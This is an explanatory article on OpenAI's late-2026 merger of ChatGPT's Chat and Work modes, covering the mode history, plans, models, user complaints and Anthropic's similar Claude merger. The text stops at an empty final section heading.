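# OpenAI's merger of Chat and Work in ChatGPT (November 2026)

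## Chat, Work and Codex before the merger

At the start of November 2026, OpenAI told ChatGPT users that it would merge two of the app's modes, Chat and Work, and keep its coding agent, Codex, separate. Mangalam (2026) reported the plan on 2 November in *OpenAI is merging Chat and Work into one ChatGPT experience*. On 29 November, the Hindi-language news site Jagran (2026) reported that selected Pro subscribers were testing the merged version. The merger brings a shared usage limit, which Sunil (2026) warned could affect heavy subscribers in *ChatGPT users may hit limits sooner as OpenAI merges Chat and Work*.

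OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), an account of its September developer conference, put the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion. In October 2026, the desktop app had a menu with two entries, ChatGPT and Codex. Under ChatGPT, a toggle switched between Chat and Work; on a phone, the same choice was in a dropdown. OpenAI's guide to the modes, *ChatGPT Work and Codex*, recommends Chat for questions, searches and brainstorming, Work for research and finished documents, and Codex for software.

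Chat and Work conversations already appeared in one list, called Recents, and a user could start either kind from the same project (a folder that keeps related chats, files and instructions together). Codex had its own view and history. The merger removes the remaining separation between Chat and Work but keeps Codex separate.

### Tokens, reasoning, agents and plugins

A language model reads and writes text in units called tokens. A short, common word is usually one token, but a long or rare word may take several. On its rate card for Work and Codex, OpenAI charges for input tokens (everything the model reads, including files and web pages), output tokens (everything it writes), and cached input (text the system has already processed and can reuse).

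A reasoning model generates text to work through a problem at length before it answers, so a reasoned answer uses more tokens than a quick one, even when the replies on the screen are the same length. ChatGPT users control how much the model reasons with a slider. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists settings from Instant, for fast everyday replies, through Medium and High to Extra High, and above them a Pro option that uses a different model. In company accounts, ChatGPT can add reasoning automatically while the slider still shows Instant, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*.

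An agent is a model that takes many steps on its own to complete a task, using tools such as a web browser, a folder of files or a command line. After each step, the model processes the result and generates its next action, both of which use tokens. A one-sentence request to an agent can therefore require far more computation than a one-sentence message in a chat.

A plugin is a connection that lets ChatGPT read from or act in another app, such as an email account, a calendar, Slack or Google Drive. The user can call one by typing "@" and the app's name, or let the model choose one. Plugins were always available outside Work too. When OpenAI added connections to Apple's iCloud Mail and Calendar on 27 October, it offered them on every plan, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*.

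### One request in Chat and in Work

Suppose a couple wants to plan a six-day trip to Portugal in April on a fixed budget, with an itinerary they can send to the friends joining them.

In Chat, the couple type their request and the model answers. It can search the web first, and since 7 October it has been able to start its reply while still searching and then add to it. The same update added what OpenAI calls Intelligent UI, replies that mix text with visual and interactive elements, so the couple might get two routes side by side or a small tool for splitting the hotel bill. When they reply that Porto is too far north, the model revises the plan and waits for their next message. After twenty minutes they have a decent plan in a chat window, but they still have to check the dates against their calendar, look at the booking sites and turn the plan into something presentable.

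In Work, the couple starts by describing the result they want. OpenAI advises including any files, constraints and criteria for review, so they attach a budget spreadsheet, connect a calendar and an email account through plugins, and ask for a finished document. The model breaks the job into steps. It might look for free dates in the calendar, find the friends' flight details in an email, open hotel and railway sites in its browser, compare prices against the spreadsheet, and write the itinerary. The couple can watch, answer questions and redirect the model, or leave it running.

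Some of those sites require an account. On 25 August, OpenAI extended Work's browser on web and mobile to some websites that need a login, according to its *ChatGPT — Release Notes*. The couple would enter their password on the login screen themselves, then hand control back to the agent. OpenAI says the model never sees the username or password, though the session may stay signed in for later tasks. Users also decide when the agent needs their approval before acting, and the couple would want to require it before the agent pays a non-refundable deposit.

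Work produces a document, and the couple can ask for corrections in the same conversation. They could also set up a scheduled task, which Work repeats at set times, to check the rail timetable each morning and report any changes.

On the web and on phones, Work runs on OpenAI's computers and cannot directly open files on the user's machine. In the desktop app, it can use local files and other programs with permission, although OpenAI may still store the messages and the context of the task in the cloud.

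On 16 October OpenAI updated the Pro option in Chat so that it made better use of plugins and could run several agents at once on different parts of a task. For subscribers with that option, the couple's errand was no longer clearly a job for Work. Most people using Chat still had to carry out the steps between answers themselves, whereas the model did this in Work. OpenAI also metered the two modes separately, because a Work task can consume much more than a Chat conversation.

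### What Codex adds for programmers

Codex is the older of the two agents. In April 2026, OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Codex?* (2026) described ChatGPT as a tool for thinking through a piece of work and Codex as a tool for handing off parts of it. The company later described Work in nearly the same terms. Work launched in July with Codex technology built in. The launch post, OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), reported that more than 5 million people used Codex each week, over 1 million of them for tasks outside software development.

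Access to a programmer's working environment remained unique to Codex. It can open a repository (the store of a project's code and its history), edit the code, run commands and tests in a terminal, and review a colleague's proposed changes. A programmer might ask it to find out why a checkout page fails on some phones. Codex would read the relevant files, reproduce the fault, change the code, run the tests, and present the edits for approval. At the end of September OpenAI added Codex Cloud, which runs such tasks in isolated workspaces on OpenAI's computers, so they continue while the programmer's laptop is asleep.

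People who don't write software could ignore all this, as Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026) said in July. Institutions that paid for usage had a financial reason to keep them out of Codex. BYU-Idaho's *Chat, Work, and Codex* (2026), a help page from August, advised anyone unsure which mode to use to open ChatGPT in a browser or on a phone. Codex appeared only in the desktop app, so nobody on the web could open "the most expensive tool by accident". Accounts with Codex Cloud lost that safeguard after about a month, because Codex Cloud also works on the web and on phones.

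### Different models behind the toggle

Moving the toggle from Chat to Work changed more than the tools. It usually changed the model as well. OpenAI gives its models a number for the generation and a name for the size of model within it:

- Astra is the most capable, for difficult coding, research and analysis.
- Sol balances capability and efficiency, and was the flagship until Astra arrived in September.
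- Terra trades some capability for speed and lower cost in everyday work.
- Luna is the fastest and cheapest.

These descriptions are based on OpenAI's model guide and its *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex*. The models used up a plan's allowance at very different rates. For a standard seat on the Business plan, OpenAI estimated that the five-hour allowance in Work and Codex would cover 5 to 45 messages with GPT-6 Astra, 15 to 150 with GPT-6.1 Sol, and 250 to 2,000 with the older GPT-5.6 Luna.

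Chat and Work received new models on different dates, and Chat was a version behind for most of October. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in Work and Codex on 22 September. A week later it began adding GPT-6.1 Sol there, describing it as better than GPT-6 Sol at coding as an agent, operating a computer and professional work. Chat did not get GPT-6 until 7 October, when it also got Intelligent UI, and OpenAI noted that this release did not change the models in Work and Codex. GPT-6.1 Terra followed in Work and Codex on 26 October, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* specify that it was not for Chat.

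The labels made it hard to tell which model Chat used. Paying users in Chat had GPT-6 Sol, but the menu called it "GPT-6". In Work the same model appeared under its full name, next to GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI's guide to the modes listed GPT-6 Sol as unavailable in ordinary conversations more than two weeks after it had begun to power them. The sources conflict about the Free and Go plans. The release note of 7 October assigned them GPT-6 Luna in Chat, but the December version of OpenAI's model guide lists GPT-5.6 Luna instead. The guide is later and repeats the point several times, so it is probably the better description of what those users have now.

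Notebookcheck reported in September that subscribers to Plus, the $20 plan, could use GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex but needed a Pro plan to use it in Chat. A Plus subscriber planning the trip to Portugal could therefore have used OpenAI's strongest model in Work but only a weaker one in Chat. By 1 December, the Work and Codex menus included the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, according to the updated edition of OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*.

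### Plans and prices

A ChatGPT user's plan determines which modes, models and reasoning settings they can use. The table gives US monthly prices. The Plus, Pro and Business prices come from OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus?*, *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* and *Premium seats are coming to ChatGPT Business* (2026). The Free and Go prices come from IntuitionLabs' *ChatGPT Plans 2026*, which records the prices on OpenAI's pricing page on 10 October. Neowin's *OpenAI debuts new $100 ChatGPT Pro plan for heavy users* gave the same $8 price for Go in the spring.

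| Plan | Price per month | Chat | Work | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Instant, plus "Think" for harder questions | Desktop app only (see below) | Yes, without Codex Cloud |
| Go | $8 | Same as Free | Desktop app only (see below) | Yes, without Codex Cloud |
| Plus | $20 | Instant, Medium, High | Yes | Yes, with Codex Cloud |
| Pro 100 | $100 | All settings, including Pro | Yes | Yes, with Codex Cloud |
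| Pro 200 | $200 | All settings, including Pro | Yes | Yes, with Codex Cloud |
| Pro 500 | $500 | All settings, including Pro | Yes | Yes, with Codex Cloud |
| Business | Per user: Standard $25, Premium $125 ($20 and $100 with annual billing) | All settings, including Pro | Yes | Yes, with Codex Cloud |
| Enterprise | Negotiated with OpenAI | All settings, if administrators allow | If administrators allow | If administrators allow |

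The entry for Work on the Free and Go plans is the least certain. At the July launch, OpenAI opened all three modes in the desktop app to every plan, as The Decoder's *OpenAI pairs its GPT-5.6 public rollout with ChatGPT Work* also reported. By October, the company's guide listed Work on the desktop only "when included for your plan and workspace", and its list of GPT-5.6 models in Work covered Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise, but not Free or Go. OpenAI may have narrowed the free offer, or its documentation may be incomplete. Every plan includes Codex, though Free and Go lack the cloud version, according to OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan*.

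The three Pro tiers differ mainly in how much use they include, but also in access to Ultrafast, a quicker service for certain models that uses up the allowance several times faster. Pro 500 includes Ultrafast in Work and Codex. Pro 200 includes it only in Codex and only for GPT-6.2 Sol. Pro 100 does not include it, and buying credits (extra usage on top of a subscription) does not unlock it.

The Go plan may show ads, and the Business plan requires at least two users, according to OpenAI's *Pricing*. In Enterprise accounts, administrators can turn off Work for some staff while leaving Chat on. They set the starting model for Chat separately from the one for Work and Codex.

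## How ChatGPT came to have separate tabs, March to July 2026

OpenAI wanted a single desktop app with no tabs. In July 2026 it released an app with a switch between Work and Codex and no obvious place to chat. A week later, after many complaints, it added the Chat and Work tabs that it is now removing.

### The superapp plan

On 19 March 2026, OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it would combine three desktop programs, ChatGPT, Codex and a web browser called Atlas, into one "superapp". The Codex desktop app was only weeks old. According to *OpenAI plans desktop ‘superapp’ to streamline user experience* (Méndez and Dey, 2026), Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told staff that the company had spread its efforts over too many apps and that the fragmentation "has been slowing us down". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, took temporary charge of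 the overhaul. The Decoder (2026) described the previous year as a rough one for OpenAI, which had shipped several standalone products that didn't always appeal to users.

OpenAI merged the teams before the apps. Simo went on medical leave in early April, and in May Brockman took permanent charge of product strategy. He wrote to staff that the company would merge ChatGPT and Codex "into one unified agentic experience for all", The Next Web reported. Thibault Sottiaux, the engineer who had built up and led Codex, now led the core product for consumers, businesses and developers. Nick Turley, who had overseen ChatGPT's growth to more than 900 million weekly users, moved to a different role. Sottiaux was therefore running ChatGPT when the two apps merged, which may partly explain why the result looked so much like Codex.

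The Financial Times reported the business reasons in June, based on interviews with more than a dozen current and former employees. Ars Technica's *Chat is dead* (2026) carried the story and took its headline from a remark by an unnamed senior employee. Although ChatGPT had nearly a billion users, the employee was expressing a view that had spread inside OpenAI, that agents were the future and would be worth more than a chatbot.

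Money was a large part of the reason ChatGPT came to have separate tabs. Most people used ChatGPT for free, while most Codex users paid. OpenAI's 2 million business customers brought in roughly 40 percent of its revenue, and the company expected that share to reach 50 percent by the end of the year. Ars Technica reported that executives had come to see ChatGPT as a way for people to discover the more valuable products. Codex's growth already gave this view some support. OpenAI reported in *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) that weekly use of Codex had grown more than sixfold since February, and that the number of knowledge workers using it was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers.

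OpenAI was also trying to catch up with Anthropic, which had concentrated on business customers from early on. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was one of its fastest-growing products. Jenny Xiao, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, told the Financial Times that the two companies' strategies were converging because both wanted to go public and investors "care more about money than dreams".

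It is harder to judge how much the planned stock market listing mattered. The Financial Times expected the overhaul to be central to OpenAI's pitch to investors. Brockman said in July that a listing was not a priority at that stage and that the company was focused on models and computing capacity, according to an edited Chinese transcript, 智东西's *OpenAI总裁放出狠话* (2026). Brockman had reasons to play down a planned listing, and the employees who spoke to the Financial Times may have exaggerated its importance. Even without a listing, the revenue figures are enough to explain why OpenAI wanted more of its chat users to try an agent.

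The plan in the June report had two stages. First, OpenAI would add prompts and features to ChatGPT that steered people towards coding tools, image generation and partners' apps, such as Canva and Booking.com. Later it would remove them, betting that its models could infer what a user wanted without being told. Separate modes belong to the first stage, because users don't need to switch between them if a model can reliably distinguish a question from a task.

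### The launch of 9 July

OpenAI introduced Work on 9 July, along with GPT-5.6, the model behind it. On the web and on phones, Work went first to Pro, Enterprise and Edu (education) accounts, with Plus and Business to follow over the next few days. The desktop changed much more, because OpenAI replaced the whole app:

| Desktop program before 9 July | What OpenAI did with it |
|---|---|
| Codex | Turned it into the new ChatGPT app, with Chat, Work and Codex |
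| ChatGPT | Renamed it ChatGPT Classic |
| Atlas | Withdrew it, with a shutdown date of 9 August |

The new ChatGPT app was therefore an expanded version of the Codex app. For people who already had Codex, a normal update replaced it with ChatGPT. They could set the new app to open in Codex and keep the old Codex icon. People who had the previous ChatGPT app were supposed to see a prompt to download the new one. OpenAI promised that ChatGPT Classic would continue to get new models, bug fixes and security patches, but Work and Codex would be available only in the new app.

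Atlas users had a month to move. OpenAI did not transfer their bookmarks, open tabs or browsing history automatically. Users could export cookies and passwords to the new ChatGPT app and bookmarks to Chrome, but had to save anything else themselves. In place of Atlas, OpenAI offered a browser inside the desktop app and an extension that put ChatGPT in Chrome's sidebar.

This was nominally the superapp from the March plan. OpenAI called the launch "the first step towards a broader vision for ChatGPT", but did not hint in its announcement that the modes were temporary.

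### What users objected to

The best-documented complaints came from Mac developers, technology writers and people posting on Reddit and OpenAI's own forum. This group was not representative of ChatGPT's users, and several of them cared far more about Mac software than most people do. But their complaints were specific, and OpenAI acted on some of them within a week.

The most common complaint was that people could not find their chats. The switch in the top-left corner offered "ChatGPT Work" and "ChatGPT Codex", with no entry for Chat. Alex Blake wrote in TechRadar's *‘Christ almighty, this is so bad’* that he saw only his five most recent conversations and had to click through to a separate list for the rest. The old app had shown them all in the sidebar. His projects had disappeared too, including one with his material for a small-claims case, and so had his custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT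 that users set up with their own instructions).

A bug report on OpenAI's forum, *macOS app does not show chat history or Projects*, came from a user who had updated from the standalone Codex app. The new ChatGPT app opened straight into Codex with all the coding projects intact, but Chat was a small floating window with no history. Every conversation was still on the ChatGPT website.

Steve Troughton-Smith, an app developer, wrote that chat was now "squirreled away in a sub section of a sub pane". He also used Codex, and resented finding his coding app under another name. His post is one of many collected in *ChatGPT Work and ChatGPT Classic* (Tsai, 2026), a round-up by the Mac developer Michael Tsai. Troughton-Smith also predicted that the change would wreck casual use of ChatGPT on the desktop. OpenAI's September count of weekly users doesn't show whether he was right, because it also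 includes people using ChatGPT on phones and the web.

The switch also required users to understand how Work and Codex differed, and the names were little help. Both used the same plugins and could do many of the same jobs. According to TechRadar, the main visible difference was that Codex showed technical details that Work hid. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, also in Tsai's round-up, asked what the difference was between a project, a task and a chat, and why only chats got a floating window. Federico Viticci, who edits the Apple site MacStories, thought the problem went beyond OpenAI. He wrote that telling ordinary chats, agents with connected apps and local coding sessions apart was "the new UX hell for these companies" (UX is user experience). He gave Anthropic slightly more credit for its first attempt. Siegler, who writes the technology newsletter Spyglass, criticised both companies.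 He thought OpenAI had copied the look and behaviour of Claude's Mac app, which he said was itself "a tangle of toggles".

Mac enthusiasts also objected to losing the old ChatGPT app, a native program that OpenAI had written for the Mac with Apple's own tools. The new one appeared to use Electron, a framework that packages web technology as a desktop program so that a company can run much the same code on Mac and Windows. TechRadar put the old app at 159 MB and the new one at 1.5 GB. Siegler accepted that Electron saves developers work but said that such apps generally perform worse. Only days earlier, John Gruber, who writes the Apple blog Daring Fireball, had praised the old app because ChatGPT could attach itself to a document open in another program and see each change as the user made it, a feature he believed existed only on the Mac.

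The old app could be hard to get back on a Mac. OpenAI's help page said the new app "may install alongside" the old one, which would then appear as ChatGPT Classic. Gruber tried this and described the results in Daring Fireball's *Can Someone Explain to Me How to Get ‘ChatGPT Classic’?* (2026). The installer did nothing while the old app was running. When he closed the old app, the installer replaced it with the new one and moved it to the Trash, and no program named ChatGPT Classic appeared. Blake could not find Classic on his Mac either and went back to a copy he had saved before updating. Windows users could get Classic from the Microsoft Store.

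### The changes of 16 July

Sottiaux announced the repairs on X, conceding that the company "didn't get totally quite right on the first try". They reached every plan, on both macOS and Windows. OpenAI listed these changes, which gave the app the layout it still had in October:

- The app gained its menu for ChatGPT and Codex, and the toggle between Chat and Work.
- The shared Recents list arrived, with options to sort, filter and pin conversations.
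- Existing ChatGPT projects showed up in the app, for use in both Chat and Work.
- Work conversations that ran in OpenAI's cloud synced between the web, phones and the desktop. Tasks that ran locally stayed on the user's computer.
- Codex stayed as it was, and so did the Quick Chats feature.

Sottiaux added that Chat history also synced across devices, and that the Chat and Work switch now matched the one on the web and on phones. So the desktop tabs began as a fix for users who could not find Chat, which OpenAI had left out of the main switch. The quickest solution was to give Chat its own entry beside Work.

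Priyadarshini (2026), in *OpenAI patches ChatGPT desktop after user backlash over its recent redesign*, presented the update as a response to the complaints, and Siegler gave OpenAI credit for correcting its mistake quickly. But Gruber, in Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Starts Cleaning Up the Utter Mess It Made of ChatGPT* (2026), asked how the company could have released the app without syncing, and called the return of chat "literally the least they needed to do". The app was still 1.5 GB. OpenAI now supported installing ChatGPT Classic, but Gruber found that for anyone who had ever installed the new app, the old app's "Install Update" button closed the program without updating it, so they had to install Classic by hand.

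The update dealt with the missing history and projects, which were the most serious faults for ordinary users. Users still had to choose a mode, and arguably had more choosing to do, since there were now two controls instead of one. OpenAI also did not include custom GPTs in its list.

### Brockman's explanation

In a video interview published on 29 July, the journalist Joanna Stern suggested to Brockman that the new interface was kind of a mess, and he agreed. "We were hoping to land with zero tabs," he said, according to the transcript in 9to5Mac's *OpenAI president admits new ChatGPT desktop app is ‘kind of a mess’*. He called the current design "incremental progress towards the future" and said OpenAI needed to put things in front of people and get feedback. He said that by "end of year, there should be no Work tab" and that Work would "seamlessly mold into ChatGPT".

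The record from before the launch mostly supports his explanation. In his May memo, he described one experience for everybody, and the Financial Times reported in June, a month before the backlash, that OpenAI meant to drop its prompts once the models could infer what users wanted. The July layout had not gone to plan, and he did not claim it had. His commitment was also narrower than "zero tabs" sounds, because he set a deadline for Work but not for Codex.

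In the same interview, Brockman said he somewhat regretted the word "superapp". According to 智东西, he thought it too small because OpenAI was adding voice, a browser and control of the computer to the software that runs Codex, and gradually moving it all from the user's machine to the cloud. He also said that more capable AI called for a simpler interface, which the July app lacked.

As evidence that the launch had still worked, Brockman said Codex had grown from 5 million to 10 million users. 9to5Mac gave the period as a few days, while the Chinese transcript gives it as two weeks and specifies weekly users.

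The two figures in that comparison count different groups of users. The 5 million figure, which OpenAI had reported in June and again at the launch, covered only Codex. *OpenAI launches small business program* (Hall, 2026) reported OpenAI's figure of 10 million on 21 July, which covered Work and Codex together. Work did not exist before 9 July, so everyone who tried it and had not been using Codex added to the total. Some of these new users may never have opened Codex.

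Stern asked whether the growth came just from "shoehorning" Codex into the ChatGPT app. "For sure there's lots of people coming in," Brockman replied. He argued that this was partly the point, because many people could get more out of AI than they did and he wanted agents to reach a mass audience. The launch did well by that standard, with some 5 million more people using an agent each week within twelve days. Ordinary growth is unlikely to explain the increase, since OpenAI had reported the same user figure, "more than 5 million", in early June and on 9 July.

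The weekly count of 10 million doesn't show whether those people liked the design, because it includes people who tried Work once out of curiosity as well as people who came to depend on it. GPT-5.6 arrived on the same day and may have drawn people in by itself. OpenAI also changed the layout on 16 July, partway through the period, so the figure mixes users of two designs. Better evidence would be how many new users came back a few weeks later, or how many people returned to ChatGPT Classic. The 10 million were also only about 1 percent of the nearly one billion weekly users Brockman cited in the interview, so nearly everyone else was still only chatting.

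The number kept rising, and by mid-October Work and Codex together had more than 40 million weekly users, according to 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026), a Chinese report on an account of Codex's history in the American publication Every. Growth on that scale three months later is hard to explain as launch-week curiosity. It suggests that many people found the agents useful, though by then they were using them in an app with a Chat tab.

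## Chat and Work overlap, and Claude merges its own modes, August to October 2026

In July, Brockman said the Work tab should be gone by the end of the year. OpenAI kept both tabs for another three months and added features from each to the other. In September, Anthropic merged a similar pair of modes in its chatbot, Claude.

### How Chat and Work grew alike

The overlap began with files and plugins. On 10 September OpenAI let web users open files from Box, Dropbox and SharePoint in both Chat and Work. The next day it announced that it would retire custom GPTs, which had disappeared from the desktop app in July, and let people convert them into plugins. Like custom GPTs, plugins can hold reusable instructions, and they already worked in both modes.

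Until 23 September, Voice, the feature for talking to ChatGPT aloud, was available only in Chat and could not use plugins. That day OpenAI gave it access to plugins, so the couple planning their trip to Portugal could ask about free dates in their calendar while cooking dinner. OpenAI also added Voice to Work on the web and on phones. There a user could ask aloud for a document, a spreadsheet or a job in the browser, then end the call and let the task continue in text. The couple still had to start the call in Work to get a finished itinerary. Free and Go users had Voice only in Chat.

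On 29 September OpenAI introduced Space, a shared area for files and documents, to eligible Pro, Business and Enterprise users. A user could turn a conversation into a Page, a document that several people can edit and comment on, each with their own ChatGPT. Producing a document for other people had been the main reason to open Work, but OpenAI did not restrict Pages to Work. When it added Slides to Space on 16 October, however, it told users to start by asking for a deck in Work.

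Dots, also introduced on 29 September, are agents that stay on between conversations. The user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and sets what it may do alone. It then works on its own cloud computer and brings back results for review. It could take over the kind of recurring job people had scheduled in Work. From 28 October some Pro subscribers in the US could also text their dot, and it could text them first, which made delegating a job feel much more like chatting. But dots fitted neither tab, and each had its own profile and setup, so anyone with access now had a third place to consider before handing over a task.

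The October update to the Pro option went furthest, because it brought an agent's way of working into Chat. Subscribers could watch several agents divide up a task within the conversation, then open each finished piece to see what the agent had done. But the Pro option did not support Intelligent UI, so subscribers in Chat had to change the setting to switch between interactive replies and parallel agents.

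Some tasks still required a particular mode. Users had to use Work to set up tasks that start when a Gmail message arrives or a Slack channel gets a new post, and to set up errands on websites that need a login. Image templates, released in September, worked in Chat but not in Work. These differences mostly reflected where OpenAI had released each feature first, and users couldn't have guessed them from the modes' names.

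### How Claude's two modes came together

Cowork is Anthropic's equivalent of Work. It applies the technology of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to research, documents and other office tasks. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, it launched on 12 January 2026 as a preview for Mac users on the Max plan and became generally available in April. Anthropic's *Choosing between Claude Cowork or Chat* explained that in Chat the user steers turn by turn, while in Cowork the user describes a goal and comes back to a finished result. OpenAI later described the choice between Chat and Work in similar terms.

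Anthropic removed the barriers between the two in stages:

- On 7 July it brought Cowork to the web and phones and gave both modes one home screen, with shared projects. Users still picked "Chat" or "Cowork" in the message box.
- On 25 August it joined their memories, so that what a user told Claude in a chat was available in a Cowork task, and the reverse. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* reported that Claude Code was not included.
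- On 16 September it announced that users would no longer have to pick a mode at all.

Anthropic said it merged Cowork and chat because people had to decide where a request belonged and could not carry work from one to the other, according to TestingCatalog's *Claude merges Cowork and chat into one experience* (2026). Digital Matters' *Claude Cowork Merger* (2026) quotes the announcement as saying that "Claude can now figure out what a task needs".

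### How a request becomes a task in Claude

Every conversation now starts as a chat. If a request requires running code or working with files, Claude continues the same conversation in a cloud environment. Anthropic's *Set up and manage the new unified Claude experience*, a guide for Team accounts, explains that each of these chats gets its own virtual machine, a simulated computer on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic stops the machine after a few idle minutes and saves an encrypted copy of its disk. The environment expires 30 days after it is created. Claude needs the desktop app and permission to reach folders and programs on the user's own computer.

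In Anthropic's example, a user asks an ordinary question about last week's sales pipeline, then requests a report in the team's usual style, with late deals flagged, and five slides for the leadership. Claude may ask a follow-up question, keeps working while the user checks progress from a phone, and returns a document and a matching deck. The user can then schedule the report for every Monday. Before September, the user would have had to start again in Cowork to get the report and slides.

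In *Cowork and chat become one Claude*, Jeroen Vonk (2026), who writes the blog SparkOne, argued that the choice of mode "does not go away" but passes to the model that will do the work, which cannot independently judge whether it chose correctly. The merger also removed the web search switch and moved the research mode behind a typed command and a menu. Vonk noted that Anthropic had published no figures on how many tasks people had been starting in the wrong mode. Without those figures, or any count of Claude's own wrong choices, it is impossible to tell whether the model chooses better than its users did.

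Users keep one control, a permission setting for each conversation. In Manual, Claude asks before it acts. In Auto, it keeps working, and an automated check reviews most actions first. Manual was the default at launch, which Vonk thought was right. By late November, Anthropic was making Auto the default on every paid plan except Enterprise, according to its *Get started with Claude Cowork*, which warns that the check can miss risky actions. So a user whose casual question sets off a long task is now less likely to be asked before Claude starts using other apps.

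### Who got it, and what stayed separate

Anthropic released the merged version to Pro and Max subscribers first, over several weeks from 16 September. It said Team and Free users would follow soon and promised Enterprise administrators at least 30 days' notice. Once a personal account had the merged version, its owner could not switch back.

In the autumn, Team owners got a setting for the merged version, which will turn on by default on 1 December unless the owner declines. Anthropic will retire the separate modes for Team on 1 February 2027. Until then, those modes will receive new models but no other new features. Free users were still not on Anthropic's late-November list of plans receiving the merged version.

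Two new tools launched alongside the merger. Claude Docs is a shared document editor in which people can mention Claude in a comment and see which changes it made. Claude Slides produces decks that users can present from Claude or download for PowerPoint. Vonk found in Anthropic's help pages that Docs launched with no version history and no way to recover a deleted document. Launch reports described both tools as betas for paying customers, but Anthropic's release notes list them on every plan, including Free, with the beta label only for Enterprise. By early October, Digital Matters had already found that Anthropic's pages contradicted each other on this. The company may have widened access after launch, which would explain the difference.

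Claude Code and the standalone version of Claude Design, Anthropic's tool for visual work, stayed separate products, although Claude Design's features also became available in any conversation. Incognito chats still opened in the old version, where Claude could not create files or run code. Anthropic also stopped accepting new users for Dispatch, a way to direct Cowork from a phone.

### How Anthropic counted usage

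Claude subscribers on the Pro and Max plans already had a single usage allowance for chat, Cowork and Claude Code, according to Zenken's *Claude Usage Limits Explained* (2026), a guide published on a company blog in June. In late May, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Anthropic had moved Claude Design from its own quota to the shared one, which annoyed some users. Anthropic could still give Cowork more generous limits within this system, and from 5 June to 5 August it doubled Cowork's five-hour limits without changing the weekly ones (Anthropic, 2026).

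The merger therefore added no new kind of activity to what counted toward usage limits, but it may have changed how usage was measured. Anthropic warned on its help page, as Vonk quotes it, that during the rollout "usage may be measured slightly differently" for accounts with the merged version, but did not specify whether those accounts would get more or less usage. Vonk called this the least flattering sentence in the documentation, since anyone who started hitting limits sooner had no figure to compare against.

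A larger risk is that the model treats a small question as a big job. *Anthropic merges its chat and agentic products into one AI assistant* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Stanford study in which agents on coding tasks used roughly 1,000 times as many tokens as simple chat reasoning. That ratio compares very different kinds of work, so it doesn't predict token use for an ordinary question in Claude, which still begins as a chat. But it does show that a wrong choice could use far more tokens than necessary. Anthropic's advice to people who often run out of usage includes telling Claude when they only want a quick answer, which means they are again choosing the mode themselves.

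### The two mergers side by side

| | Claude | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Agent mode launched | Cowork, January 2026 | Work, July 2026 |
| Merger announced | 16 September 2026 | Start of November 2026 |
| First users | Pro and Max subscribers, over several weeks from 16 September | A small number of desktop users, at the start of November |
| Who chooses how to handle a request | The model | The model |
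| Coding agent | Claude Code stays separate | Codex stays separate |
| Usage before | One allowance for chat, Cowork and Claude Code | Chat metered apart from Work and Codex |
| Usage after | Still shared, with possible small differences in measurement during the rollout | One allowance for ChatGPT and Codex from December |

The two designs are similar for users, and the main difference is in how usage is metered. Anthropic had settled the question of a shared usage allowance months before it merged its modes. OpenAI is changing both its modes and its metering at about the same time, so a ChatGPT subscriber who reaches the usage limit sooner in December will find it hard to tell which change is responsible.

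### Whether OpenAI copied Claude

On 2 November the Spanish-language site Hipertextual published *ChatGPT copia a Claude con un cambio clave* ("ChatGPT copies Claude with one key change"; Erard, 2026). The article was milder than its headline. It noted that Anthropic had done something similar in September, and reported that OpenAI was already testing its own version with a small number of desktop users.

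Anthropic announced its merger about six and a half weeks before OpenAI announced its own, and Pro and Max subscribers were using it before OpenAI began testing. But OpenAI had confirmed its superapp plan in March, and Brockman's statement about the Work tab appeared on 29 July, seven weeks before Anthropic's announcement. A December rollout also fits the deadline he gave then, so there is no sign that Claude's merger made OpenAI change its plan or hurry.

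Anthropic launched its shared home screen for chat and Cowork three weeks before Brockman's interview, so the record does not show that it took the idea from him either. The week it launched, Heath (2026), in *Anthropic gets closer to an AI super app*, described both companies as already pursuing the same kind of product. The Decoder expected Anthropic to merge its modes "much like OpenAI plans to do", and noted that the French company Mistral had recently done so. By July, at least three companies were working towards a single assistant, and each could see what the others were doing.

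Claude's version may still have influenced details of OpenAI's, and outsiders can't rule that out from dates alone. The timing of the new document tools is weak evidence either way. OpenAI released Pages 13 days after Claude Docs, probably too soon to have built it in response, and Slides a month after Claude Slides. The case for imitation is stronger for Work itself, which launched six months after Cowork. Both products put a company's coding agent behind a simpler screen for people who don't write code.

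## The merged experience and its rollout, November and December 2026

OpenAI announced the merger in an email to ChatGPT users. News sites were reporting it by Monday 2 November, and the Brazilian site TecStudio published *OpenAI une abas Chat e Work do ChatGPT no desktop* (2026) at 15:33 UTC that day. In the passage Sunil quotes, OpenAI promised that users could go "from exploring an idea to having ChatGPT carry it through" in one place. They could have it make a website or a presentation, or run errands online, using their own files and connected apps, "while reviewing and guiding its work". Codex would remain separate in the desktop app.

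Work could already do all three of those jobs, but the merger changes where a person asks for them. OpenAI's *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits*, a help page from about the same date, said that from December the company would "bring the agentic capabilities of Work into the main ChatGPT experience". So Work is the mode that disappears as a separate place, as Brockman had described the plan in July.

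TecStudio linked the change to users' confusion over the tabs. In the quoted passage, OpenAI gave a different reason, which was continuity between thinking about something and getting it done. The two reasons are broadly compatible, since people who had started a conversation in the wrong mode faced both confusion and a break in continuity.

Because Codex remains separate, users still have to choose between it and ChatGPT. Someone who wants a website can describe it to ChatGPT and edit the result, or open Codex and work on the code. Most people will never need Codex. A programmer making a small site could reasonably start in either.

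### From a question to a finished presentation

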